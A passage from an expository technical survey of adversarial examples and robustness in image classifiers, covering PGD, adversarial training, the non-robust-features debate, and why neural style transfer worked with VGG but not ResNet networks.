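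The fast gradient sign method uses one gradient, calculated at the original photograph, so it works best when the loss is nearly linear all the way to the edge of the norm ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which recalculates the gradient after each of many small steps:

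new x = Π(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss))

Here α is the step length. The projection Π returns the image to the nearest point of the norm ball whenever a step takes it outside. For an L∞ ball, this means keeping each pixel within ε of its original value.

In the two-pixel network, the first step of an attack on (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.03 gives (0.47, 0.23). The second step gives (0.44, 0.26), which projection changes to (0.45, 0.25). The one-step attack found the same image, because the gradient of a linear network is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD can reach a higher loss than the one-step attack.

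PGD might still miss the worst perturbation, since the loss can have many separate maxima. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of a few test images. The maxima it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They accepted that a few isolated, much higher maxima could exist, although gradient methods would rarely find them.

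### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over W: the average of [maximise over δ in S: L(x + δ, y; W)]

W stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label of image x, and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner problem is an attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, the program repeatedly attacks a batch of images with PGD and then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

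Changing the weights in the outer step also changes which perturbation is worst, so the step might not lower the maximum loss. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers this maximum. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for a network attacked with PGD. But the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, which suggests that violating these assumptions does little harm.

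Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks on one-step adversarial examples in 2014. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, this training gives no protection against PGD. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust in general.

Training against PGD gave the following accuracies, with the change to each pixel limited to 0.3 for MNIST digits and 8 of 255 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 photographs.

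| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made against a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly but only 6.4% after the one-step attack, so the improvement was large. The CIFAR-10 network, however, misclassified more than half of the photographs under PGD, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness "still far from satisfactory". The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once perturbations slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

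Large networks did better. A straight line that separates two groups of points may not separate the small squares around them, and a network needs more capacity to represent the more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training on the same digits worked.

### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

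The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training can raise accuracy when training images are scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowers it on full datasets. They explained the drop in accuracy with a small mathematical model.

Each example in the model has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the average.

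An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is still close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only its sign stays 95% accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier in their model. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on unaltered data. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of the data, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, or its total error would exceed 1%. It must therefore usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. After the attack, the 95% of cases with a correct strong feature look like such disagreements, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right. Its accuracy under attack is at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%.

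More data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the distribution. The theorem does not show whether photographs have the same structure. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. For photographs, an accurate and robust classifier may well exist, since people are fairly good at both, but nothing in ordinary training favours it.

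### Gradients that people can recognise

Tsipras and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and displayed it as a picture, after only scaling it and clipping extreme values. The gradient looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other features of the object that a person would consider important, although nobody had trained the networks for this.

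They then used PGD with much larger limits than in training. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, they trained with an L2 limit of 1 and attacked with a limit of 40. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 change of 40 is about 0.1 per number, about sixteen times the average change in Szegedy and colleagues' attacks on AlexNet. The altered images for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals. The altered images for robust networks had visible characteristics of another class, and people could often mistake them for real members of it. Blending the original with the altered image in varying proportions produced a plausible, gradual change from one class to the other.

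This resembles the attack in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white toy problem. It also separates two factors that differed between DeepDream and a typical attack. The loss, the optimiser and the size of the change were the same for both kinds of network, so the difference in the pictures must come from the networks. The evidence consists of example images, and Tsipras and colleagues described their work on gradients as exploratory. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) later tested such images on people. At the largest changes reported, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the starting category.

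### Defining non-robust features

If a robust network's gradient shows what people see, an ordinary network's gradient might show something real that people do not see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed exactly this. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

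the average of y · f(x) is above zero

and robustly useful if

the average of [the smallest y · f(x + δ) over allowed δ] is above zero

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unmodified inputs, but an attack can remove or reverse that correlation. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which an attack with ε = 0.06 reduces to 0.84. The scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attack reduces it to −0.95.

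Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argued that adversarial examples need not be a malfunction. In their account, the attacker reverses patterns that predict the label, and adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn the same patterns from similar data. To test this, they used input optimisation to build two kinds of training set.

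### A training set made by feature inversion

The aim of the first experiment was a training set that contains the features a robust network uses and as few others as possible. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and, for every CIFAR-10 training photograph x, solved

minimise ‖g(z) − g(x)‖ over images z with pixel values between 0 and 1

where g(x) stands for the activations in the last layer before the logits. This is feature inversion without a regulariser. The optimisation started from a different training photograph, picked at random regardless of class, and ran for 1,000 steps. The finished image received the label of x.

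Suppose that x shows a frog and the optimisation starts from a photograph of a truck. The features that the robust network uses change from the truck's values to the frog's. The method assumes that all other features stay roughly as they were in the truck. Because the starting photograph is random, those features then carry no information about the label "frog".

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images, without adversarial examples, and tested it on ordinary photographs from the test set. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD attacks with L2 limits of 0.25 and 0.5.

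| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on images inverted through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on images inverted through the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust network's images gave a partly robust classifier, so vulnerability to adversarial examples comes at least partly from the data. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different attack loss lowered the accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so weak testing is unlikely to explain the result. The result also held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the robust network, so the images probably did not merely encode the robust network's weights.

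The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.25 it correctly classified 77.3% of its training images, 62.5% of test photographs that had gone through the same inversion, and 48.3% of ordinary test photographs. Part of the gap therefore comes from the usual drop in accuracy on unseen images, and part from the difference between inverted and real images.

Most images made with the ordinary network still looked like the starting photograph, yet a classifier trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy. If the photograph showed a truck and the label was "frog", a person would see a wrongly labelled truck, but the image could still contain enough features of a frog for the classifier to learn from.

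### A training set with labels that look wrong

The second experiment used attacks instead of inversion. For each photograph x, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t and solved

minimise loss(z, t) over images z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

against an ordinary ResNet-50, using 100 steps of PGD. The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet with broad classes. They labelled the result t, so to a person nearly every image in the training set has the wrong label. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

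They chose the target class t in two ways. In the random-label set, t was any class with equal probability. In the shifted-label set, t was the next class in the list, so aeroplanes were labelled as cars, cars as birds, and so on. A network that learned only from what people can see in the shifted-label set would classify real aeroplanes as cars and score close to zero.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with broad classes |
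|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network whose training data labelled every aeroplane as a car still classified many real aeroplanes correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that occur in real photographs of the target class. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set in the same style, the networks scored 55% and 44%, so the result does not depend on quirks of the original test photographs.

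A network trained on the shifted-label set could learn from either the visible objects or the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network with the labels shifted in the same way, it scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% for the true labels. They then built the set with a robust network instead, whose small perturbations should contain few non-robust features. With the hidden patterns gone, the new network learned from the visible objects, scoring 65.5% for the shifted labels and 5.8% for the true ones.

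Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the shifted-label set. Adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features, though five architectures are a small sample.

The findings also matter for feature visualisation. If an ordinary classifier relies partly on patterns that mean nothing to people, a regulariser that removes those patterns from the image also removes part of what the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless the network is trained to make this possible.

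### Inversion and visualisation without a regulariser

A robust network removes much of the need for regularisers. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the inversion experiment from random noise, taking 10,000 steps with no penalty and using the same method and layer for the robust and ordinary networks. Only the robust network produced images that looked like the original photographs.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that a robust network's activations are approximately invertible, so optimising an image to match a photograph's activations also recovers the photograph's main features. Plain gradient ascent on single features produced pictures that were easier to understand than those from ordinary networks, even when the ordinary networks were used with regularisers. The same technique could add a feature to an existing photograph or produce a gradual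 transition between two photographs.

In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to turn a classifier's activations back into images, using the classifier's layers in reverse order. The generator reconstructed photographs better from a robust network's activations than from those of ordinary networks, and it was much less complex than other recent methods for inverting ImageNet features. They also used it to transfer style, remove noise and detect unusual images.

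Much of the natural look of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from deep layers came from the penalty. With a robust network, the preference for natural images comes from the weights, so the image is better evidence about that network. It is poor evidence about an ordinary network with the same architecture, because adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

### Testing the explanation

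In August 2019, the journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that nobody failed to reproduce the results, and that two researchers who had been sceptical independently rebuilt the second experiment and got it to work. One comment extended the findings to style transfer, which worked on a non-VGG network once that network was robust. Another argued that non-robust features are one case of the familiar problem of classifiers relying on superficial correlations, and that researchers should study many kinds of robustness, not just robustness to small perturbations.

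A more specific worry was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier using only ten demonstrably robust features. For CIFAR-10, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label set, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, but only 6.8% on the shifted-label set. Goh concluded that visible features explain part of the random-label result, possibly more than his simple classifier could detect, but he found no sign of them in the shifted-label result.

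*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply by the original paper's six authors, explains the difference with a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, at 1.1, and half dogs, at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1, so the feature weakly predicts the label. With swapped labels, every dog labelled "cat" is at −0.9 and every cat labelled "dog" is at 0.9. The feature then strongly predicts the wrong label on real photographs, and the attack is too weak to change that.

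Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, objected that the definition can count a feature as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this but pointed out that such mixtures cannot explain the shifted-label result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

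Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered photographs that all had wrong labels. It still did well on the original test set, which showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. The labels were another model's mistakes, and Engstrom and colleagues suggested that these could pass on that model's features. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs, for example, will label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label learns the same association, which is often right for real frogs. On this reading, Ilyas and colleagues' experiment also passes one network's features to another, and its result remains surprising mainly because people cannot see those features.

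### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The strongest counter-evidence came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f without containing anything that other networks recognise. He trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and minimised

loss of f for the target class + average loss of the ten others for the true class

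inside the norm ball. The second term penalises any change that also misleads the other ten. He then tested the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in making them.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

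Nakkiran built shifted-label training sets from these examples. New networks trained on them scored 75.9% and 70.8% on the shifted labels but only 2.5% and 2.8% on the true ones, so they had learned from the visible objects. The perturbations therefore fooled f almost every time without containing useful features of the target class.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image was plain black or plain white with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A classifier that checks the brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then altered its prediction for almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so its weakness came from memorising wrong labels rather than from any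 pattern in the images.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples are features, so removing flaws from training will not be enough to eliminate them. They added that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor help a new network learn to classify ordinary images, which supports the link between transfer and useful features. The reply is fair, but it means the original title overstates the claim. Ordinary PGD tends to find features because it follows the gradient, while a different objective finds examples just as close to the photograph that exploit flaws in a single network.

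The reply is less convincing in arguing that a network trained on Engstrom and colleagues' shifted-label set prefers the hidden features to the visible ones. They cited scores of 43.7% for the hidden features and 16.2% for the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD, the score for the hidden features was also higher with L2 perturbations (33.2% against 27.3%), but it was lower with L∞ perturbations (23.7% against 40.4%). Nakkiran's L2 limit was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks can clearly learn from non-robust features, but whether they prefer them seems to depend on the attack and its size.

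An attacker can also use these features to damage a network through its training data. Nakkiran pointed out that the second experiment works in reverse. If someone imperceptibly alters every training photograph but keeps the correct labels, the network learns to give shifted labels to unaltered photographs. By symmetry with the original experiment, this should happen for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images.

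### Why robust gradients become meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues studied the gradients in a simple case with two classes. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points with the same spread, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The best classifier is linear, and if the features vary independently, its weight for each feature is that feature's mean divided by its variance. If μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the weights are 1 and 10. The gradient then points almost entirely along the second feature, 79 degrees away from the line joining the two centres.

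They showed that adversarial training keeps the correct mean but acts as if each variance σ were larger:

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the size of the attack used in training. If 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14 and the weights 0.84 and 0.73. The gradient is now only 35 degrees from the line between the classes, so following it makes a member of one class look more like the other. The classifier has lost some accuracy in exchange, because the second feature had very little variation and deserved its large weight.

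Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so a more general account assumes that natural images fill only a thin part of image space, often called a manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes meaningful gradients to off-manifold robustness, which means that changes leading away from natural images hardly affect the network's output. If changes from one natural image to another still affect the output, the gradient must point mostly along those changes, which a person can recognise. Nakkiran's attack relies on the network being sensitive to off-manifold changes, since he aimed for steps that leave the manifold.

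To measure this, the 2023 paper compared networks' gradients with separate estimates of the score, the direction in which an image most quickly becomes more probable as a natural image. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks lost accuracy and similarity. This fits the account, because a network that has to ignore very large changes must also ignore some that turn one natural object into another. More robustness therefore does not always give better pictures.

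### Features that share directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels, so their directions have to overlap.

Suppose that a layer with two channels represents three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network reads the strength of a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its arrow. For the first feature, the reading is

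f1 − ½f2 − ½f3

If an attacker lowers f2 and f3 by 0.2 each, the reading of f1 rises by 0.2 even though f1 itself hasn't changed. In a larger layer, 200 other features that each overlap with the first by 0.05 could shift its reading by 1 if each changed by 0.1. Many small effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but here they add up across features inside the network as well as across pixels.

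Superposition would explain Nakkiran's examples well. Two networks can learn the same features but arrange them differently, so an attack that exploits overlaps in one network need not work on another. The shifted-label experiment is harder to explain this way. Interfering features may be unrelated to the target class, yet new networks learned from the perturbations to recognise real members of that class. Superposition could explain that result if features that often occur together also tend to overlap. Otherwise it can explain only some adversarial examples, and non-robust features are still needed to explain the rest.

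### Robust classifiers and human judgement in 2026

Tsipras and colleagues expected robust networks to agree better with human vision, because people also ignore small changes to pixels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this by using four robust classifiers to predict which category individual people would choose for an image. The classifiers were right 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as chance. The majority choice of other participants predicted the same answers with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so disagreement among people does not explain the failure.

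The result depended on the images. On images optimised to make two other models disagree, all four classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, though less well than other people did. The same was true of 17 other classifiers that were not used to make the images, taken from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. When the comparison also included how strongly each classifier favoured its answer and how confident the participants were, the two convolutional networks among the four agreed weakly with people.

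A classifier's position on such a ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether it responds to the same differences between images as people do. Adversarial training controls what a network does inside a small norm ball around each training photograph, but image optimisation can go far outside that ball, where even a robust network can respond to differences that people do not notice or miss differences that they do.

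## Why style transfer worked with VGG and failed with ResNet, 2018 to 2021

Adversarial training let people invert and visualise a network's features without regularisers. Style transfer already worked without such training when the frozen network was a VGG. When people replaced the VGG with a newer classifier, such as a ResNet, the pictures were noisy and took on a painting's colours but few of its brushstrokes. This was surprising because ResNets classify photographs more accurately than VGG networks. In 2018, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* described VGG's success as a mystery and discussed several possible explanations.

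### Lost information or a difficult gradient

One explanation was that VGG networks are large enough to keep information that doesn't help with classification, which other networks discard. Another was that other networks lose spatial detail because they shrink their feature maps more aggressively. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* added a third, that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of many modern networks make the image hard to optimise.

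The article then presented an attractive result from GoogLeNet, which otherwise gave poor ones. The method optimised scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels and applied random transformations at each step. Neither change affects the network's weights, so GoogLeNet's activations must contain enough information about the painting's style, at least in this example, and lost information cannot be the whole explanation. Optimising pixels with the same random transformations gave a worse picture, so the transformations alone were not enough. The result is weaker evidence about checkerboards, because the improvement could come from the Fourier variables favouring broad shapes over fine detail.

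### Style transfer with a robust ResNet

Another explanation came from the work on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on their shifted-label dataset. Nakano (2019) noticed in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* that VGG learned much less from it than the others.

As Nakano acknowledged, this comparison shows only how well each architecture picks up the non-robust features of a ResNet-50. But it suggests a reason for VGG's success. If a network responds to patterns that people cannot see, the optimiser can lower the style loss by adding those patterns without making the picture look more like the painting. If the network picks up fewer of them, the optimiser has to rely more on visible features. The random transformations may also have helped GoogLeNet in this way, by weakening the invisible patterns.

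To test the idea, Nakano ran the same style transfer algorithm with an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-19. For both ResNets, the style loss used the outputs of the network's four main stages, and the content loss used the output of the third. For VGG-19, Nakano used the same layers as Gatys and colleagues, again with average pooling instead of max pooling. The optimiser was L-BFGS, which converged faster than Adam. The best settings differ between networks, so Nakano tried a small grid of them for each image and picked each network's best output by eye.

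The robust ResNet produced far better pictures than the ordinary one, although only the weights differed. Its pictures looked as good as VGG-19's at first glance, but they were slightly noisier and contained artefacts, which were more obvious when optimisation started from noise instead of the photograph. In synthesised textures, the artefacts were mild with VGG-19 and severe with the robust ResNet. Nakano suggested that the artefacts might come from ResNet's max pooling or from filters whose width is not a multiple of their step, neither of which adversarial training changes.

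The outputs were picked by hand, so the comparison covers only each network's best pictures, as judged by one person. This does not obviously favour one network, since all three got the same treatment, but it does not show how often each gives a good result. A wider search might also have found better settings for the ordinary ResNet. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the large difference between the two ResNets. The better ResNet's near-tie with VGG-19 is less certain, because the layers and the pooling differed too.

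Nakano doubted that robustness was the reason for VGG's success. Earlier studies had found VGG networks only slightly more robust than ResNets. They had also found AlexNet more robust than VGG, yet AlexNet was not known for good style transfer. Robustness might therefore be sufficient for good style transfer but not necessary.

### Robust layers instead of robust predictions

In a reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues reported that style transfer does work with AlexNet when the style loss uses its first four convolutional layers, although checkerboard patterns appear. When they used different networks for the content and style losses, an ordinary ResNet-50 was good enough for the content loss, but the choice of network for the style loss greatly affected the result.

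The starting image may explain part of this. Du (2020) found in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?* that removing the content loss has no visible effect when the optimisation starts from the photograph, because the image already has the photograph's layout. If Ilyas and colleagues also started from the photograph, their content network had little effect on the result.

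They then turned to the style network. People usually measure a classifier's robustness by its final predictions, but the style loss depends only on inner layers. Ilyas and colleagues therefore defined a measure for a single layer f:

R(f) = average of [largest ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ for x′ in a small ball around x] ÷ average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

The first average is over images x, and the second is over pairs of images x₁ and x₂. R(f) compares how far an attacker can move the layer's activations with the typical distance between the activations for two different images, so a low R(f) means the layer is robust.

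The two-pixel network's features, h1 = 2a − b and h2 = a + b, can each be treated as a small layer. Suppose that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so that a typical pair of images is (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). These images differ by 0.6 in h1 and 1.2 in h2. An attacker who may move an image by an L2 distance of 0.05 can change h1 by 0.05 × √5, or 0.112, and h2 by 0.05 × √2, or 0.071. This gives R(h1) = 0.112 / 0.6 = 0.19 and R(h2) = 0.071 / 1.2 = 0.06. The first layer is less robust because it is sensitive to the difference between the pixels, which hardly varies in these images.

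By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues then computed the style loss from one layer at a time. Every layer of the robust ResNet was robust, and even its last layer alone transferred some style. With VGG and AlexNet, style transfer worked from early layers but failed from later, less robust ones.

In VGG and AlexNet, the robust layers are also the early ones, so depth could explain the result instead of robustness. The robust ResNet's last layer is better evidence for robustness because it is both deep and robust. But Ilyas and colleagues did not change the robustness of a VGG layer while keeping everything else the same, so the link between robustness and style transfer remains a correlation.

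In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues found a similar resemblance between VGG-16 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 when they made adversarial examples by distorting a network's inner features. Examples made with VGG-16 transferred to another classifier better than those made with an ordinary ResNet-50, and adversarial training made the ResNet-50's examples transfer better.

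### VGG networks with random weights

A network learns non-robust features in training, so an untrained network is a useful test. Gatys and colleagues had failed to synthesise textures using a VGG network with random weights. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, suspected that the problem was the scale of each layer's contribution to the loss. They drew VGG-19's weights from a normal distribution and weighted the layers so that each had a similar effect on the gradient at the pixels. The resulting textures were almost indistinguishable from those made with a trained network, which did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns. Style transfer also worked with the random weights.

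He and colleagues did, however, select the random weights in their network. For each layer in turn, they drew several sets of weights, used each set to reconstruct a photograph of a monkey, and kept the set with the lowest loss. Du regarded this selection as a very weak form of training.

Du gave VGG-19 random weights, without selecting among them, and style transfer worked almost as well as with trained weights. The quality depended on the distribution the weights were drawn from. Weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 gave better pictures than the best normal distribution Du found, which in turn gave better pictures than the narrower distribution He and colleagues had used. Weights set at random to either +0.1 or −0.1 did about as well as the uniform ones.

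Training still helped. When Du replaced each trained weight with +0.1 or −0.1, depending on whether it was above its layer's average, the pictures were visibly better than with random signs. All these comparisons rely on example pictures.

### Residual connections

In 2021, *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, by Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, compared VGG-19 with ResNet-50, using both trained and random weights. The random VGG transferred style about as well as the trained one, while the random ResNet failed, so VGG's advantage may lie in its architecture.

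The main difference between the two architectures is the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. If F is the input to a block and r is what the block computes from it, the new activation is

max(0, F + r)

Wang and colleagues removed these connections from an untrained ResNet-50, made it more like a VGG in other ways, and then put the connections back.

| Untrained network | Residual connections | Style transfer |
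|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fails |
| ResNet-50 with the connections removed | No | Much better, and closer to VGG than to ResNet |
| The same with smaller first-layer filters, a simpler block and max pooling | No | Closer still to VGG |
| The VGG-like version with the connections restored | Yes | Worst of the group |

Wang and colleagues also added other parts of a ResNet to VGG-19, including larger first-layer filters and batch normalisation, which rescales activations within the network. They found that these changes had much smaller effects. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished architectures, because removing the residual connections improved the results and restoring them undid the improvement. But they altered untrained networks, and training could change how much the connections matter.

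Wang and colleagues argued that residual connections let a few activations grow very large. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the activations these connections carry forward are never negative. If a channel's activation is 5 and the next block computes +1, the new activation is 6, whereas without the connection it would be 1. Only a large negative value from a later block can bring it back down, and they suggested that a block may be unable to produce one without also producing large positive values in other channels. When they tracked individual activations through the layers, the peaks tended to grow with depth.

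To measure how uneven a layer's n activations are, they converted them to probabilities p with a softmax and calculated the normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log n) × Σ p log p

The entropy H is 1 when all the activations are equal, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), and close to 0 when one dominates. For (0, 0, 0, 10), it is about 0.001. H fell with depth in the untrained networks with residual connections but stayed high in those without them.

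Peaks matter because the style loss squares its errors. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1 at one position in the painting, so their diagonal entries in the Gram matrix are 100 and 1. If the first channel is 10% too weak in the new image, the squared error in its entry is (100 − 81)² = 361, whereas losing the second channel altogether gives a squared error of only 1. The optimiser therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and does little to match the rest. Wang and colleagues argued that this is why ResNets transfer colours, which early layers capture, but not strokes, which depend more on the deeper layers where the peaks are.

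### Smoothing the activations

Moving the residual connection elsewhere in the block would reduce the tendency of activations to grow. But when Wang and colleagues tried one such change, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62%. They therefore left the network unchanged and applied a softmax to each layer's activations before computing the content and style losses, a method they called activation smoothing.

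Smoothing was evaluated on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People saw a painting and two stylised pictures, and chose the picture that resembled the painting more closely. Each comparison went to 30 people. The table gives the percentage who chose the picture made with smoothing.

| Network with smoothing | Against itself without smoothing, trained | Against itself without smoothing, random | Against standard VGG-19, trained | Against standard VGG-19, random |
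|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% | 62.7% | 74.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% | – | – |

Smoothing helped the other networks much more than it helped VGG-19, as one would expect if VGG-19 has no large peaks to correct. The raters judged only the resemblance to the painting, so the percentages do not measure how well the objects in the photograph were preserved.

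Wang and colleagues also used a trained VGG-19 to measure the style loss of the finished pictures, averaged over 100 pairs of photographs and paintings. Smoothing reduced the loss from 38,000 to 23,000 for the trained ResNet-50, and much more, from 1.8 million to 34,000, for the one with random weights. Pictures made with a standard trained VGG-19 had a loss of 25,000, even though this test favours VGG. The difference between that and the smoothed, trained ResNet-50 is small compared with the variation between pairs.

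The reason for the improvement is less certain. Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying the activations by a small constant also works. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, likewise found that multiplying by 0.001 gave pictures about as good as the softmax did, though they judged only a few examples by eye. Multiplying a layer's activations by c multiplies its Gram matrix by c² and its style loss by c⁴. The ratio of the largest entry to the others stays the same, so that entry dominates the layer's loss as much as before. Scaling instead changes how much the layer counts relative to the content loss and to any layers with a different scale.

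The entropy measure does not separate these effects. Multiplying (0, 0, 0, 10) by 0.1 gives (0, 0, 0, 1), and a softmax gives almost the same result. This raises the measured entropy from 0.001 to 0.91, although one channel still dominates. Some of the benefit of smoothing may therefore come from a better balance between the losses. Smoothing changes the size of both losses, but Wang and colleagues list one pair of loss weights for each architecture, so their comparison does not rule this out.

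### Whether the two explanations conflict

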